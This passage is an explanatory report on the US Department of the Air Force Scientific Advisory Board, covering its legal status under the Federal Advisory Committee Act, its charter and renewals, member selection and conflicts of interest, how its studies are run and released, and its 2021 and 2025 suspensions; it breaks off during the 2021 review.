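# The US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board: its members, its studies and its status as a federal advisory committee

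## What the board is and the law it works under

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of up to 20 outside experts who advise the Secretary of the Air Force on science and technology. The secretary is the civilian head of the department, which includes both the Air Force and the Space Force. Members come from universities, companies and national laboratories, and a few are retired generals. They are not paid for the work, apart from travel expenses. Each year the secretary gives the board a few topics to study, and the board also reviews research at the department's own laboratory. The board also advises the senior officers of the two services, the chief of staff of the Air Force and the chief of space operations, according to the U.S. Air Force's July 2026 announcement, *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board*.

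The board only gives advice, and the salaried Air Force officers and employees who make the decisions may ignore its recommendations. It is easy to confuse with the *Air Force Studies Board*, a separate group that the private, nonprofit National Academies have run since 1962 under the department's sponsorship.

### Origin

The board began in 1944, before the Air Force was a separate service, when General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, set up a Scientific Advisory Group chaired by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. Most of the first members were academics, and Arnold wanted them to produce a long-range forecast of the research that air power would need. By the board's own account, their study, "Toward New Horizons", supplied many of the early Air Force's research and development goals.

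At the end of the war the group became a standing board with a secretariat inside the Air Staff, the service's headquarters. It added engineers and scientists from industry and government, and worked mainly through panels that each covered a technical field and issued regular reports. By the early 1980s the board had replaced the panels with teams formed for individual studies. It still works this way, although its 2022 charter also lists five permanent subcommittees. The board was called the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board until 2022, when it took its present name.

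### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Advisory committees had multiplied across the government by 1972, when Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to govern how agencies set them up and use them. In the act's opening findings, which EPIC's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) reprints, Congress called them "frequently a useful and beneficial means of furnishing expert advice". The act responded to a perception that some committees duplicated others, worked inefficiently and had too little oversight, as the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federal Advisory Committees* explains.

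The act covers almost any committee that an agency establishes or uses to get advice, according to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* guide from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. About 1,000 such committees, with some 70,000 members, are active in a typical year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*.

Every advisory committee needs a charter that sets out its mission, its duties and how it operates. The agency files the charter with the congressional committees that oversee the agency, the Library of Congress, and a secretariat at the General Services Administration, which monitors advisory committees across the government. The committee may not meet or take any action until the charter is filed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

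FACA also calls for a membership that is fairly balanced in its points of view, and for safeguards against undue influence by the official who appoints the members. Congress wrote these provisions as guidelines for committees that it creates itself, and told agency heads to follow them only "to the extent they are applicable" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). Congress can settle the balance of its own committees in the statutes that create them, but for the Scientific Advisory Board, the officials who receive the advice also judge whether the membership is balanced.

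The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires every meeting to be open to the public. The agency must publish timely notice of each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, unless the President decides otherwise for reasons of national security. Anyone interested may attend, speak or file a written statement, subject to reasonable rules. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public may inspect and copy its minutes, reports, drafts and agendas, except for material the government may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

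An agency may close a meeting under one of the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act, such as the one for classified information, but it must still publish a notice of the meeting. For example, the Federal Register's *Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* announced a two-day meeting in Alexandria, Virginia, in March 2024, with both days closed to the public.

### The charter

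The charter on the board's website dates from May 2022. Under that charter the board has three duties:

- to conduct studies on topics that the Secretary of the Air Force deems critical;
- to recommend applications of technology that would improve the department's capabilities;
- to review, independently, the quality and relevance of the department's science and technology programs.

The board's third duty is to review the Air Force Research Laboratory. Each review lasts a week and covers staff, money and facilities as well as the science. The bylaws the members adopted in 2014 describe a cycle of about five reviews a year. The board reviews each of the laboratory's directorates every second year, looking at roughly half of its portfolio each time, so it covers nearly all of the laboratory's work in four years.

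The board may not take up a subject on its own initiative. All of its work, including the laboratory reviews, must answer a written assignment, called terms of reference, that the Secretary of the Air Force, the Secretary of Defense or the Deputy Secretary of Defense has approved.

Official descriptions differ on whom the board reports to. According to its website, it reports directly to the Secretary of the Air Force, and the bylaws add the chief of staff. Under the charter, it reports to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense through the Secretary of the Air Force. The charter is the more authoritative source, since the board could not lawfully meet without one. The difference probably matters little from day to day, because the Air Force secretary normally picks the studies and hears the results. But the leaders of the Defense Department (called the Department of War in official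 documents of 2026) also approve every member's appointment and control the renewal of the charter, so an Air Force secretary cannot keep the board going alone.

FACA requires each advisory committee to have a Designated Federal Officer, who has a good deal of practical control over its work. For this board, the officer must be a civilian employee of the Defense Department or a service member on active duty. The officer calls and approves every meeting of the board and its subcommittees, prepares the agenda, and attends each meeting in full unless an approved alternate takes over. The officer may also adjourn a meeting after judging that the public interest or the rules require it. The charter's estimate is about four board meetings a year. The officer decides when to hold them, with input from the board's chair and the Secretary of the Air Force.

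The bylaws give this post to the executive director of the board's secretariat, and Lieutenant Colonel Steven Ingraham held it in May 2026. The board's military director chooses the executive director and is also the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, which develops and buys the service's equipment. The arrangement makes a government official responsible for keeping the board within the law, which was a main purpose of FACA. It also means that the board's members, who are outsiders, cannot lawfully meet unless the officer calls a meeting.

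Under its charter, the board advises on broad technological problems in research, engineering, manufacturing and organizational structure, not on individual procurements. Nobody may assign it a matter that would make a member take a personal and substantial part in a purchase or act as a contracting official. So the board could report on whether a type of sensor is mature enough to use, but not on which company should get the contract to build it. This is an obvious precaution for a panel that recruits partly from industry, but a limited one, because a finding that some technology is ready for use can be worth a great deal to the companies that make it, even if no contract is yet on offer.

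### Discretionary status and renewal

The charter describes the board as a "discretionary" committee, meaning that an agency chose to create it and can choose to end it. A committee is non-discretionary if a statute or a presidential directive mandates it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). No statute requires the Scientific Advisory Board, so the Defense Department can abolish it without asking Congress.

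The charter describes the need for the board as continuing, but the board terminates two years after the charter's filing date unless the department renews it. A notice about another committee, the Air University Board of Visitors, reproduced by Bureauify, sets out the procedure for renewing discretionary committees. The agency consults the secretariat at the General Services Administration and submits a written determination, approved by the agency's head, that the committee serves the public interest. A copy goes to the White House Office of Management and Budget.

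The department has renewed the board on schedule in each even year since 2022. The first two announcements, both published in the Federal Register as *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2022 and 2024), are nearly identical. Both list the same three duties, limit the board to 20 members, set terms of one to four years and provide no pay.

The 2022 notice cites paragraph (d) of the federal regulation on the authority for setting up committees, which covers committees that an agency creates on its own authority. The 2024 notice instead cites paragraph (a), which covers committees that a statute requires. Taken literally, that would have meant the department could not abolish the board. It was almost certainly a mistake, since the notice names no such statute, and the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from May 6, 2026,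 returns to paragraph (d) and uses the word "discretionary". The notices seem to be written from a template without close checking. The 2026 one invites the public to comment on the mission of the "DAC-MPT", which is a different advisory committee.

The 2026 renewal kept the limit of 20 members but changed the description of the board's work somewhat. According to the summary in Govly's *Renewal of Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board (DAF SAB)* (2026), a listing on a site for government contractors, the board evaluates technologies for their contribution to "warfighting effectiveness", a phrase absent from the 2022 and 2024 notices. The board still advises on science and technology programs. Its website has the 2022 charter, which has been renewed twice since. The 2024 notice directed readers to the General Services Administration's FACA database, where agencies file their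 charters.

### What the board costs

The board's 2022 charter estimated its annual operating costs at $840,622 for travel, meetings, and federal and contract support, and listed personnel separately as 1.4 full-time staff. Govly reports a 2026 estimate of $3,873,592, which includes personnel along with travel, meetings and contract support. The 2026 estimate is about 4.6 times the 2022 one, but the two cover different costs.

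How much of the gap could personnel explain? Not much, if the staff stayed the same size. Suppose that a full-time employee costs the government $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, which is a generous assumption. Then 1.4 of them add $350,000, the comparable total for 2022 comes to about $1.2 million, and the 2026 estimate is still more than three times as high. To close the gap entirely, each full-time position would have to cost over $2.1 million. (If the "federal support" in the 2022 figure already included some staff pay, the unexplained part is larger still.)

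Something else must have changed. The department may have planned more studies and meetings for the board, or assigned more people to it. Or it may have started including the cost of staff time it had previously left out, in which case the board could be doing the same work at the same real cost. The two totals don't show which of these happened, and both are forecasts the department made when it renewed the charter, not records of actual spending.

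## How members are chosen: the appointments of July 2026

On July 20, 2026, the department announced 14 appointments to the board, with Pamela Evans as chair and Patrick Stadter as vice chair. The Secretary of the Air Force had nominated all 14, and the Secretary of Defense had approved them. The board was empty before they joined because the Defense Department had dismissed the previous members in 2025. After the appointments, six of the 20 seats were still vacant.

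The U.S. Air Force's announcement gave the members' names and titles but not their employers. Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*, an article for the trade site ExecutiveGov, listed some of the employers: Iowa State University, Sandia National Laboratories, the defense company RTX, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center run by the university. Several members once held senior posts at Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, the Aerospace Corporation, NASA, or the Air Force Research Laboratory, whose work the board reviews. Smith did not match members to organizations, but other sources do so for some of them.

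Patrick Antkowiak comes from industry. He is a former chief technology and strategy officer of Northrop Grumman and sits on the board of the software company AspenTech, according to his profile from NACD, an association of company directors. Stadter runs programs for defending forces against aircraft and missiles at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research center of Johns Hopkins University, according to the laboratory. Brent Appleby worked at the nonprofit laboratory Draper from 1983, apart from two years at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to an old Draper announcement. Robert Behler, now retired, was an Air Force major general and later ran the Pentagon's office for operational weapons testing from 2017 to 2021.

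Mark McDaniel has a less technical background, in law, education and aerospace policy, and served on NASA's advisory council under five of the agency's heads. These details come from *Strong Applauds Mark McDaniel Appointment to Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2026), a press release that the office of Dale Strong, the congressman for Huntsville, Alabama, issued four days before the official announcement. In it McDaniel thanked Strong and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "for their faith in me", spoke of technology developed in Alabama and looked forward to "being a voice for that". This is a slightly odd ambition for an independent adviser, though such statements are common in press releases.

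At least two of the 14 members the Air Force called "new" had served before. Nils Sandell became the board's 24th chair in March 2022, according to AFMC Command News' *Sandell sworn in as DAF Scientific Advisory Board Chair*. Stadter served from 2015 to 2022 as a panel member, studies chair and vice chair, and led studies on fighting in heavily defended areas, on combining data to find targets, and on space warfare. The other eight appointees are Evans, Mark Ackermann, Michael Bear, Suzanne Beers, Josh Erling, James Moreland Jr., Kevin Saeger and Grant Stokes.

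### From nomination to oath

The rules for choosing members are in Instruction 90-1401, which dates from February 2023 and which the Department of the Air Force (2026) amended by memorandum in April 2026. A nomination goes through these steps:

1. The Designated Federal Officer puts out a call for nominations each year, through the department's websites, social media, public affairs contacts and senior leaders. Anyone may nominate a candidate. The nominator sends a résumé, a biography and contact details, explains why the person is qualified, and confirms that the person is willing to serve.
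2. A selection board reads the nominations and recommends candidates and alternates. On it sit the executive director and deputy executive director of the advisory board's secretariat, the Designated Federal Officer (if that is someone else), and the advisory board's chair, vice chair or both. The chief scientist of the Air Force and the chief science officer of the Space Force join when they are available.
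3. The office of the secretary's administrative assistant searches for each candidate in the House and Senate databases of registered lobbyists, and records the results.
4. The Designated Federal Officer checks again that the candidates are willing, and the Air Force general counsel's office checks that the nominations comply with the law and the charter.
5. The Secretary or Under Secretary of the Air Force approves the list.
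6. The Pentagon's White House Liaison Office, which handles political appointments between the White House and the Defense Department, reviews the approved list.
7. The Defense Department's committee management officer and its lawyers check the names against federal regulations, the charter and the board's plan for a balanced membership.
8. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense makes the appointments. Nobody else has the authority to do so unless a statute or the President directs otherwise.
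9. Air Force ethics lawyers review each appointee's financial disclosure report and signed ethics declaration.
10. The appointee completes the personnel paperwork and takes the oath of office, by telephone or video if necessary. The department allows 30 days for this last stage, and appointees have 72 hours to answer the invitation that starts it.

Political appointees can stop a candidate when the list reaches the Air Force secretary's office, the White House Liaison Office, or the office of the Secretary of Defense. The instruction does not require them to give a reason. The two general counsels are also political appointees, but their offices only check that a nomination is lawful.

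The White House Liaison Office has a role in appointing the board's unpaid engineers. Formally, it can only recommend changes, which go back to the Air Force secretary for a decision. But a nomination can't proceed without written proof of the office's approval, so in practice the office can veto it unless someone more senior overrules the office.

The same leaders can also propose candidates. The Designated Federal Officer asks senior leaders for nominations and receives names from the office of the Under Secretary, who may later approve the list. This is legitimate under an open call, but it means that political appointees can propose a candidate to the selection board and then approve that candidate afterward.

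Technical people have the most say at the selection board, where the advisory board's chair and vice chair are the only members from outside government. In 2026 both were probably absent, because the dismissals had left their posts vacant. Unless the shortlist predated the dismissals, government employees drew it up by themselves.

### Qualifications, terms and workload

Members must be US citizens who can obtain at least a Secret clearance, according to the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Member Selection Process*. Most members hold a doctorate, although the board does not require one, and most work in science and technology as researchers or technical managers. In the official list of the 2026 group, 11 of the 14 members have the title "Dr." The permitted backgrounds also include logistics and business management, as Inside Defense reported when the Defense Department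 renewed the board.

The nomination form for fiscal year 2025 uses ratings from 1 to 5 across 26 fields of expertise, including artificial intelligence. Presumably the ratings help the selection board spot fields where the advisory board is weak. A candidate with a long record in a crowded field could then lose out to someone less eminent in a field that no member covers.

The charter and Instruction 90-1401 both allow government employees to be members, but the board's selection page excludes them, along with active-duty military personnel and anyone on loan to the government from another employer. (Appleby went to DARPA on such a loan and would have been ineligible during those two years.) Since the charter prevails, the exclusion looks like a policy that the department could drop. The policy is sensible because the board's value lies in outside advice, and a federal employee may have to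 criticize a program that a superior runs. It doesn't cover the staff of laboratories such as Sandia, who work for the contractor that operates the laboratory.

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board describes its membership on its welcome page as a mix of "private and public sector leaders". The public sector leaders need not be federal employees. A professor at a state university, for example, works in the public sector but not for the federal government.

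Members work unpaid for about 38 to 43 days a year. They don't get Defense Department email addresses, identity cards or network access. A member who attends fewer than two meetings in a year normally loses their seat, and no one may serve on more than two Defense Department advisory committees or subcommittees at once.

The Defense Department must renew each appointment annually, whatever the length of the term, and a member whose renewal is late can't vote. The department can therefore end a four-year term early by declining to renew the appointment. After two consecutive four-year terms, a member must leave for at least 12 months before serving again. The chair and vice chair typically hold their posts for two years.

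### The April 2026 change to the criteria

The Department of the Air Force issued its memorandum on April 17, 2026, with the stated purpose of removing all content related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Under the 2023 text, the selection board judged nominees on their expertise, education and experience, and on "diversity of thought, and considerations of diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". The new text lists only "expertise, education, and experience".

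The memorandum also removed the diversity office's seat on the department's selection board and ended the office's review of the finished candidate list for compliance with diversity policy. It dropped a contact list that Designated Federal Officers had used as a starting point for spreading the call for nominations. That list included the Society of Women Engineers, the National Society of Black Engineers and ten similar groups and events.

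The selection board should still look for people with varied careers in government, the military, industry, universities, federally funded research centers and other organizations. "Diversity of thought" disappeared along with the demographic considerations, although it comes closer than they do to the balance in points of view that FACA requires. That requirement still applies, and Defense Department officials still check each list against the plan for a balanced membership.

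It is unclear whether the change affected the July appointments. They came three months after the memorandum, but the selection board may have met before it. More broadly, the change probably affects who applies. Anyone can still nominate a candidate, but the department no longer has a standing instruction to tell these engineering societies that the call is open.

### Fourteen seats at once

The selection board normally picks candidates for about a quarter of the seats each year, or five out of 20, so the 14 appointments of July 2026 were nearly three years' worth. A new Secretary of the Air Force usually inherits a board that earlier secretaries chose and cannot replace a majority of it until the third year. In 2026, one Air Force secretary and one Secretary of Defense chose every member, including the chair.

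Gradual turnover also means that most members in any year have already worked on a study and can show newcomers how to do one. The return of Sandell and Stadter makes up for some of the lost experience. If all 14 members received four-year terms, their terms would all end in 2030. The department can avoid this by giving some members shorter terms or by filling the six vacant seats in later years, but it did not announce the length of anyone's term.

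### Advisers who work for defense contractors

The board needs members who understand radars and missiles, so it has to recruit some from the organizations that build them. The objection is that these members may steer the Air Force toward technologies their employers sell, or may learn what the Air Force is likely to want before their employers' competitors do. Even honest members may favor their employers' technologies, because an engineer who has spent 20 years on one kind of sensor will tend to believe in it.

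Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, in March 2021. She argued that appointees from both parties had turned out to have undisclosed conflicts of interest, and that these "cast doubt on the impartiality of these advisory boards". Her office quoted the letter in a press release, *Warren Applauds Secretary Austin’s Decision to Suspend Dozens of Pentagon Advisory Boards* (2021). Warren was writing about Pentagon boards in general. Most of the examples in the press release are political allies whom the first Trump administration had appointed in its last weeks, and it names nobody from the Scientific Advisory Board. The letter is a reason to examine the rules that all these boards share, but it is not evidence that this board gave biased advice.

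Warren asked for strict rules on conflicts of interest and recusal, limits on working for foreign governments and entities, and disclosure of lobbying by board members and of lobbying directed at them. Instruction 90-1401 now covers a small part of this. The search of the lobbying databases can reveal that a candidate is a registered lobbyist, but not who lobbies members once they are on the board.

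The instruction also requires each member to complete ethics training and file a financial disclosure report. Ethics lawyers review the report after the Secretary of Defense has approved the appointment but before the member takes the oath or gives any advice, so a lawyer who finds a serious conflict has to reopen a decision the Secretary has already made. The report is confidential. The government's database of advisory committees has an entry for each member's occupation or affiliation, so an outsider can usually learn who employs a member, but not what shares the member owns or which companies pay the member for consulting.

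Members from outside the government serve as special government employees, meaning experts with temporary or intermittent federal appointments who must follow federal ethics rules. The main conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for them to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. An advisory committee member may, however, work on a matter that affects their employer's whole industry, as long as the employer has no special stake in the outcome. The official responsible for the appointment can also waive the ban in writing, after deciding that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

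The charter's bar on procurement work is stricter, but it applies only to purchases. Shortly before the department announced the 2026 members, ExecutiveGov, which carried Smith's report, published news of a $199 million Air Force contract for Stadter's employer, APL, to work on the Sentinel nuclear missile. The charter would keep any board member, from APL or elsewhere, out of a decision to award a contract like that.

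But suppose the secretary asked the board whether interceptors for hypersonic missiles are ready for use. Stadter oversees work on such interceptors at APL, so he would be an obvious person to ask, and a favorable answer could bring the laboratory more work. No contract would be involved, so the procurement bar would not apply. The question would affect many companies and laboratories, so the conflict-of-interest statute might not apply either, unless APL stood to gain much more than the others. The board's usual assignments are broad questions like this one, and the main protection against a biased answer is the other members of the study, if they know the subject well enough to object and work for other employers.

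## How a study is assigned, carried out and released: the four studies of 2024

The board's four studies for fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024) were Enhancing Operational Cybersecurity, Protecting Critical Technology, Winning Strategic Competitions, and War Winning Weapons. The board started work on them at a six-hour meeting in Alexandria, Virginia, on September 11, 2023. The agenda in the Department of the Air Force's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) allowed an hour to introduce each study but gave no titles, only "FY24 Study #1" and so on. (The department uses the same title for all its notices of board meetings.)

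### Choosing the topics

The Secretary of the Air Force chooses the topics each year, sometimes jointly with the chief of staff. In October 2014, Secretary Deborah Lee James and General Mark Welsh announced three topics for 2015, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine: cyber weaknesses in the computers built into aircraft and spacecraft, drones in defended airspace, and quantum systems. Earlier topics on the board's list of studies include the disposal of Herbicide Orange (1974) and the medical side of letting women fly the U-2 spy plane (1989).

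The secretary also approves the terms of reference for each study. One example is the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Space Domain Battle Management* (2024), a draft for a fiscal 2025 study of how the department commands operations in space. The background section describes the problem: many of the command systems date from a time when the threats in space were more limited, and they work poorly with newer systems that must react much faster. The draft then gives the board seven tasks:

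- survey the relevant sensors and weapons of the United States and its adversaries;
- survey the US command systems and operations centers, both current and in development;
- work out how to set priorities, given the needs of other forces that rely on space;
- find ways to give commanders a useful picture of what is happening;
- find ways for automation to help commanders choose what to do;
- assess how the systems could survive an attack;
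- identify shortfalls and recommend ways to fix them.

The board was to brief the secretary's office in April 2025 and publish a report in September 2025. The 2024 schedule also called for a briefing in April and a report in September.

The wording of an assignment like this influences the answer somewhat. A panel told to find shortfalls in space command systems is unlikely to report that the planned systems are good enough, or that the money would be better spent elsewhere. The secretary made the final decision on the terms of reference, but the members probably had some chance to object, since the agenda for their first meeting on the 2025 studies included half an hour on the terms.

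The secretary can also add a topic outside the annual cycle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here’s What USAF’s Science Board Is Studying Now* described the four studies first planned for fiscal 2023, and by May 2023 the board had a fifth, on generative AI. In a June 2023 talk reported in DefenseScoop's *Kendall*, Frank Kendall, then the Secretary of the Air Force, said he had asked the board for a small team to look "fairly quickly" at military uses of tools like ChatGPT, and for a more permanent group on AI. He thought generative AI had limited military use so far because it could not be trusted to write truthful documents.

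### Study panels and the full board

A study chair leads a panel of members through each study. The Department of the Air Force (2023) scheduled a midterm review for March 30, 2023, at which the chairs of that year's studies would report their progress to the board. One of these studies was on moving target indication, the use of radar to detect moving aircraft and vehicles. The panels were to give their final briefings on June 15, and the department's May 2023 notice allotted an hour to each of the five.

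The board has 20 seats and carries out four studies a year, so each panel would have about five members if nobody served on two panels and nobody joined from outside. Studies have sometimes had far more people. According to the 2014 press release, 54 scientists and engineers would work on the three topics for 2015.

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's 2022 charter allows for extra people through its five permanent subcommittees, whose members need not belong to the board:

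- *Aeronautical Capabilities and Operations*;
- *Command, Control, Communications, Computers, Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, which also covers cybersecurity and electronic warfare;
- *Commercial Technology Trends and Opportunities*, for leaders of the commercial technology industry;
- *Emerging Science*, which ranges from quantum computing to medicine;
- *Space Capabilities and Operations*.

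Each of the five can have up to 15 members, for a total of 75, almost four times the size of the board. None deals only with AI, although two include it among the fields their members should know.

A subcommittee may report only to the board, and neither it nor its members may update a federal official, even orally. The full board must discuss the subcommittee's advice at a publicly announced meeting before the advice goes to an official. Without this rule, an official could take advice directly from a few chosen experts and bypass the committee that FACA regulates.

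The rule covers study panels if they are legally subcommittees, which they probably are. The charter uses that word for any "subcommittees, task forces, or working groups" that support the board, and a study panel works separately and then briefs what the notices call the "Parent Board". The paperwork is less clear, because the draft terms of reference for the space study don't cover methods, membership or support. Instruction 90-1401 requires a subcommittee's terms of reference to cover all three, among other things, as the Department of the Air Force sets out.

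If the panels are subcommittees, the board had to deliberate on the four studies of 2024 before anyone briefed the secretary in April. The board discussed them on March 21 and 22, with 90 minutes a day scheduled for each study, but the agenda lists only "updates". The June agenda includes votes on other work but none on the four studies. In 2019, by contrast, the board held a meeting specifically to give that year's studies majority approval, according to Inside Defense. The March sessions may have satisfied the charter, which requires deliberation but doesn't mention a vote, or the board may have voted at another meeting.

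Most of a panel's work probably takes place without public notice. Under the charter, a subcommittee may have to follow the board's rules on notice and openness if it includes a majority of the board's members. A panel of five would be far smaller than a majority.

### Reviews of the laboratory

The board also regularly reviews the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its three reviews in fiscal 2024 covered electronics and weapons for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters); lasers and high-power microwave weapons; and the contest for control of the radio spectrum.

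The terms for all three are in the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Science & Technology Review*. According to the terms for the uncrewed aircraft, the department planned to build at least 1,000 and to field the first in 2028, so it needed sensors and other equipment that were cheap, small and light. The board had to work out what the aircraft would need, find gaps in the laboratory's work, and look for research on other aircraft that the laboratory could redirect. Ten research units were to take part.

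The Scientific Advisory Board's 2014 bylaws set out a cycle of reviewing the laboratory one directorate at a time. The board now describes reviews that each follow a military mission across the whole laboratory. This is better for judging whether separate research programs together produce something the Air Force can use, but research with no obvious link to a chosen mission could go unreviewed for years.

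The terms assign these reviews to the whole board, so the question about subcommittees doesn't apply to them. Individual members may do research for a review but may not make recommendations on the board's behalf. The Department of the Air Force's May 2024 notice set aside an hour at a June 25 meeting for the briefing and vote on each review. The results then went into a briefing for the secretary, senior acquisition officials, the laboratory's commander and others, and into a report from the board's chair to the secretary.

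Under each set of terms, the review is also not expected to involve any "particular matters" under the conflict-of-interest statute. This suggests that the department expects members from industry to take part in most reviews, even on subjects such as laser weapons.

### How the department closes a meeting

FACA generally requires open meetings, but the department closed all six meetings in the table below to the public. The Designated Federal Officer first takes a request for closure to the department's advisory committee office and the Air Force's lawyers. The secretary's administrative assistant then approves it. The officer should submit the notice at least 30 days before the meeting, so that it appears in the Federal Register at least 15 days before. If the notice is late, the officer must request a waiver and explain the delay.

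The last meeting in the table was a midterm review of the 2025 studies, which Montalbano (2024) reported in the Inside Defense article *AFSAB to meet to consider FY-25 studies*.

| Meeting | Date of notice | Days of notice | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 15, 2023 | May 25, 2023 | 21 | Final briefings on the 2023 studies |
| September 11, 2023 | August 25, 2023 | 17 | Start of the 2024 studies |
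| March 21–22, 2024 | March 27, 2024 | None | Updates on the 2024 studies |
| June 25–26, 2024 | May 17, 2024 | 39 | Votes on the laboratory reviews |
| September 10, 2024 | August 15, 2024 | 26 | Start of the 2025 studies |
| January 30–31, 2025 | December 10, 2024 | 51 | Midterm review of the 2025 studies |

The Department of the Air Force published its March 2024 notice five days after the meeting had ended, with no explanation. The notice still invited the public to send written statements, and it said the meeting's purpose was to "formally commence" the 2024 studies, which had started six months earlier. The same phrase appears in the notice for the September 2023 meeting, so someone probably reused the old text. The public cannot attend a closed meeting, but timely notice lets people send in their views before the members meet.

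Anyone may send a statement of any length at any time, and the Designated Federal Officer must pass it on to the members. But it is hard to write a useful statement about a study identified only as "Study #3". The May 2023 notice printed the titles of all five studies, so the department could have done the same in 2024.

The Department of the Air Force's August 2024 notice gives the standard reason for closing the meeting, that it "will involve discussions involving classified matters". The closure covered the whole day, including the opening remarks and an hour of training and updates from the board's secretariat. A department can be more selective about what it closes. Justia's *Department of the Air Force 2016* (2016) lists a notice for a winter meeting of the same board with portions open to the public. When the Army Science Board, the Army's equivalent, met to vote on its own four studies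 for fiscal 2024, its Federal Register notice named one study and identified it as classified.

Closing the June 2024 meeting to the public may not have kept out defense companies. The board met at the Aerospace Corporation's campus in California, and one stated purpose was to "engage with warfighter and defense industry partners". Meeting with companies is a reasonable way to learn about technology, but some may have had access to the board that ordinary citizens did not.

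### What the public can read

After a study ends, the public can read only what the department releases, which excludes classified material. An unclassified report may also have a distribution limit, which can restrict it to government employees and contractors. The secretary's public affairs office clears documents for release, and its release number appears on each page of the terms of reference for the laboratory reviews.

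Readers can look for the reports themselves at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Defense Department's archive of technical documents, which may require registration. They can also request the board's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

The board tells the public very little about some of its studies. Its published abstract for Winning Strategic Competitions summarizes the subject, but the one for War Winning Weapons gives no findings, only a contact address. Even the assignment for an older weapons study, *Munitions for the 2025+ Environment and Force Structure* (2011), was more informative. It names the kinds of targets that future weapons would have to hit, including buried structures, mobile air defenses and fighters that are hard to see on radar.

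The board's 2015 quantum study shows how much more it can disclose. Its chairman at the time, Werner Dahm, discussed the findings with a reporter, according to ExecutiveGov. The board saw promise in quantum sensors for navigation and timing, but little benefit in paying for research on quantum communications. It also advised the Air Force to shift its attention from quantum computing hardware to algorithms, because Dahm thought the software was too immature for the machines to be very useful. The advice was also useful to researchers and companies outside the Air Force, and seems unlikely to have helped an enemy.

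There are good reasons to keep much of the board's work secret. The directed energy review, for example, had to consider which US missions and components an enemy's lasers or microwaves could damage. Publishing those findings would give the enemy a list of targets, and a detailed report on weaknesses in Air Force networks would show hackers where to attack. Secrecy may also make the advice more honest, since laboratory staff will probably talk more freely about a failing project if they won't be quoted in the news.

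This secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the advice was any good, or whether members favored technologies that their employers sell. The department also decides for itself what to withhold, and some of the withheld material may criticize its own programs. It could keep a particular weakness secret without withholding the whole study. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department as a whole, published its *DSB Report on Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024) as an executive summary, with the names of the two co-chairs and appendices for the terms of reference and the board's membership. The subject was at least as sensitive as that of Enhancing Operational Cybersecurity. The Air Force's board could publish similar summaries for most of its studies, even if some had to be short.

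### What happens to the recommendations

The Air Force may reject the board's advice, but it is supposed to respond. Under Instruction 90-1401, the Designated Federal Officer must track every recommendation, send it to the right offices, and make sure the board gets a timely response with the Air Force's final position. The officer also keeps a current list of all recommendations and what the Air Force did about each.

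This list would be the best evidence of whether the board has any influence, but the instruction does not require the officer to publish it. The instruction does require a check, by August 30 each year, that the department's entries in the government's database of advisory committees are complete. Even with full figures, a high acceptance rate might not show influence, because a board can get one by recommending what the Air Force already plans to do.

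### The studies of 2025 and 2026

The board started four more studies on September 10, 2024, including the one on space command systems. According to a March 2025 notice from the Department of the Air Force, two days of panel sessions and updates on the studies were planned for late March 2025. The department cancelled the meeting after the Defense Department paused the board's work. The pause began on March 7 and was to last 45 days, until about April 21, which left at most nine days for the briefing planned for April. The Defense Department dismissed the members later that year, so the board may never have finished the studies.

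The board could not follow its usual calendar in fiscal 2026 either. It would normally have started its studies in September 2025 and briefed the secretary in April 2026, but the 14 new members did not arrive until July, when less than three months of the fiscal year remained.

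## How the board was suspended and restarted: 2021 and 2025

Since 2021 the Defense Department has twice removed all the board's members and later restarted it. Both times, a new Secretary of Defense ordered the removal within about three months of taking office, and the order covered nearly every advisory committee in the department. Neither secretary criticized the board in the order or gave a reason specific to it.

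### The zero-based review of 2021

On January 30, 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a zero-based review, in which every advisory committee in the department had to justify its existence from scratch. His order, *DoD Advisory Committees* (Department of Defense, 2021), immediately suspended the committees' work and ended most members' service by February 16. During the review, the department could not create or renew a committee without permission from Austin or his deputy.

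The Air Force's board is number 37 on the list attached to the order. Its sponsor, the Secretary of the Air Force, had until April 30 to submit a "business case" for keeping it. The case had to explain how the board's work served the National Defense Strategy, and could consider whether one committee might take over the work of several. Austin would then decide whether to keep, change, merge or end the board. The department set earlier deadlines for its best-known boards, February 16 for the Defense Business Board and March 12 for the Defense Science Board.

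John Roth, the acting secretary, was responsible for making the Air Force's case, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin Slashes Hundreds of Volunteer Advisory Positions*. Only two of the 12 sponsors had permanent appointees in late February, so most of the officials defending the boards were temporary.

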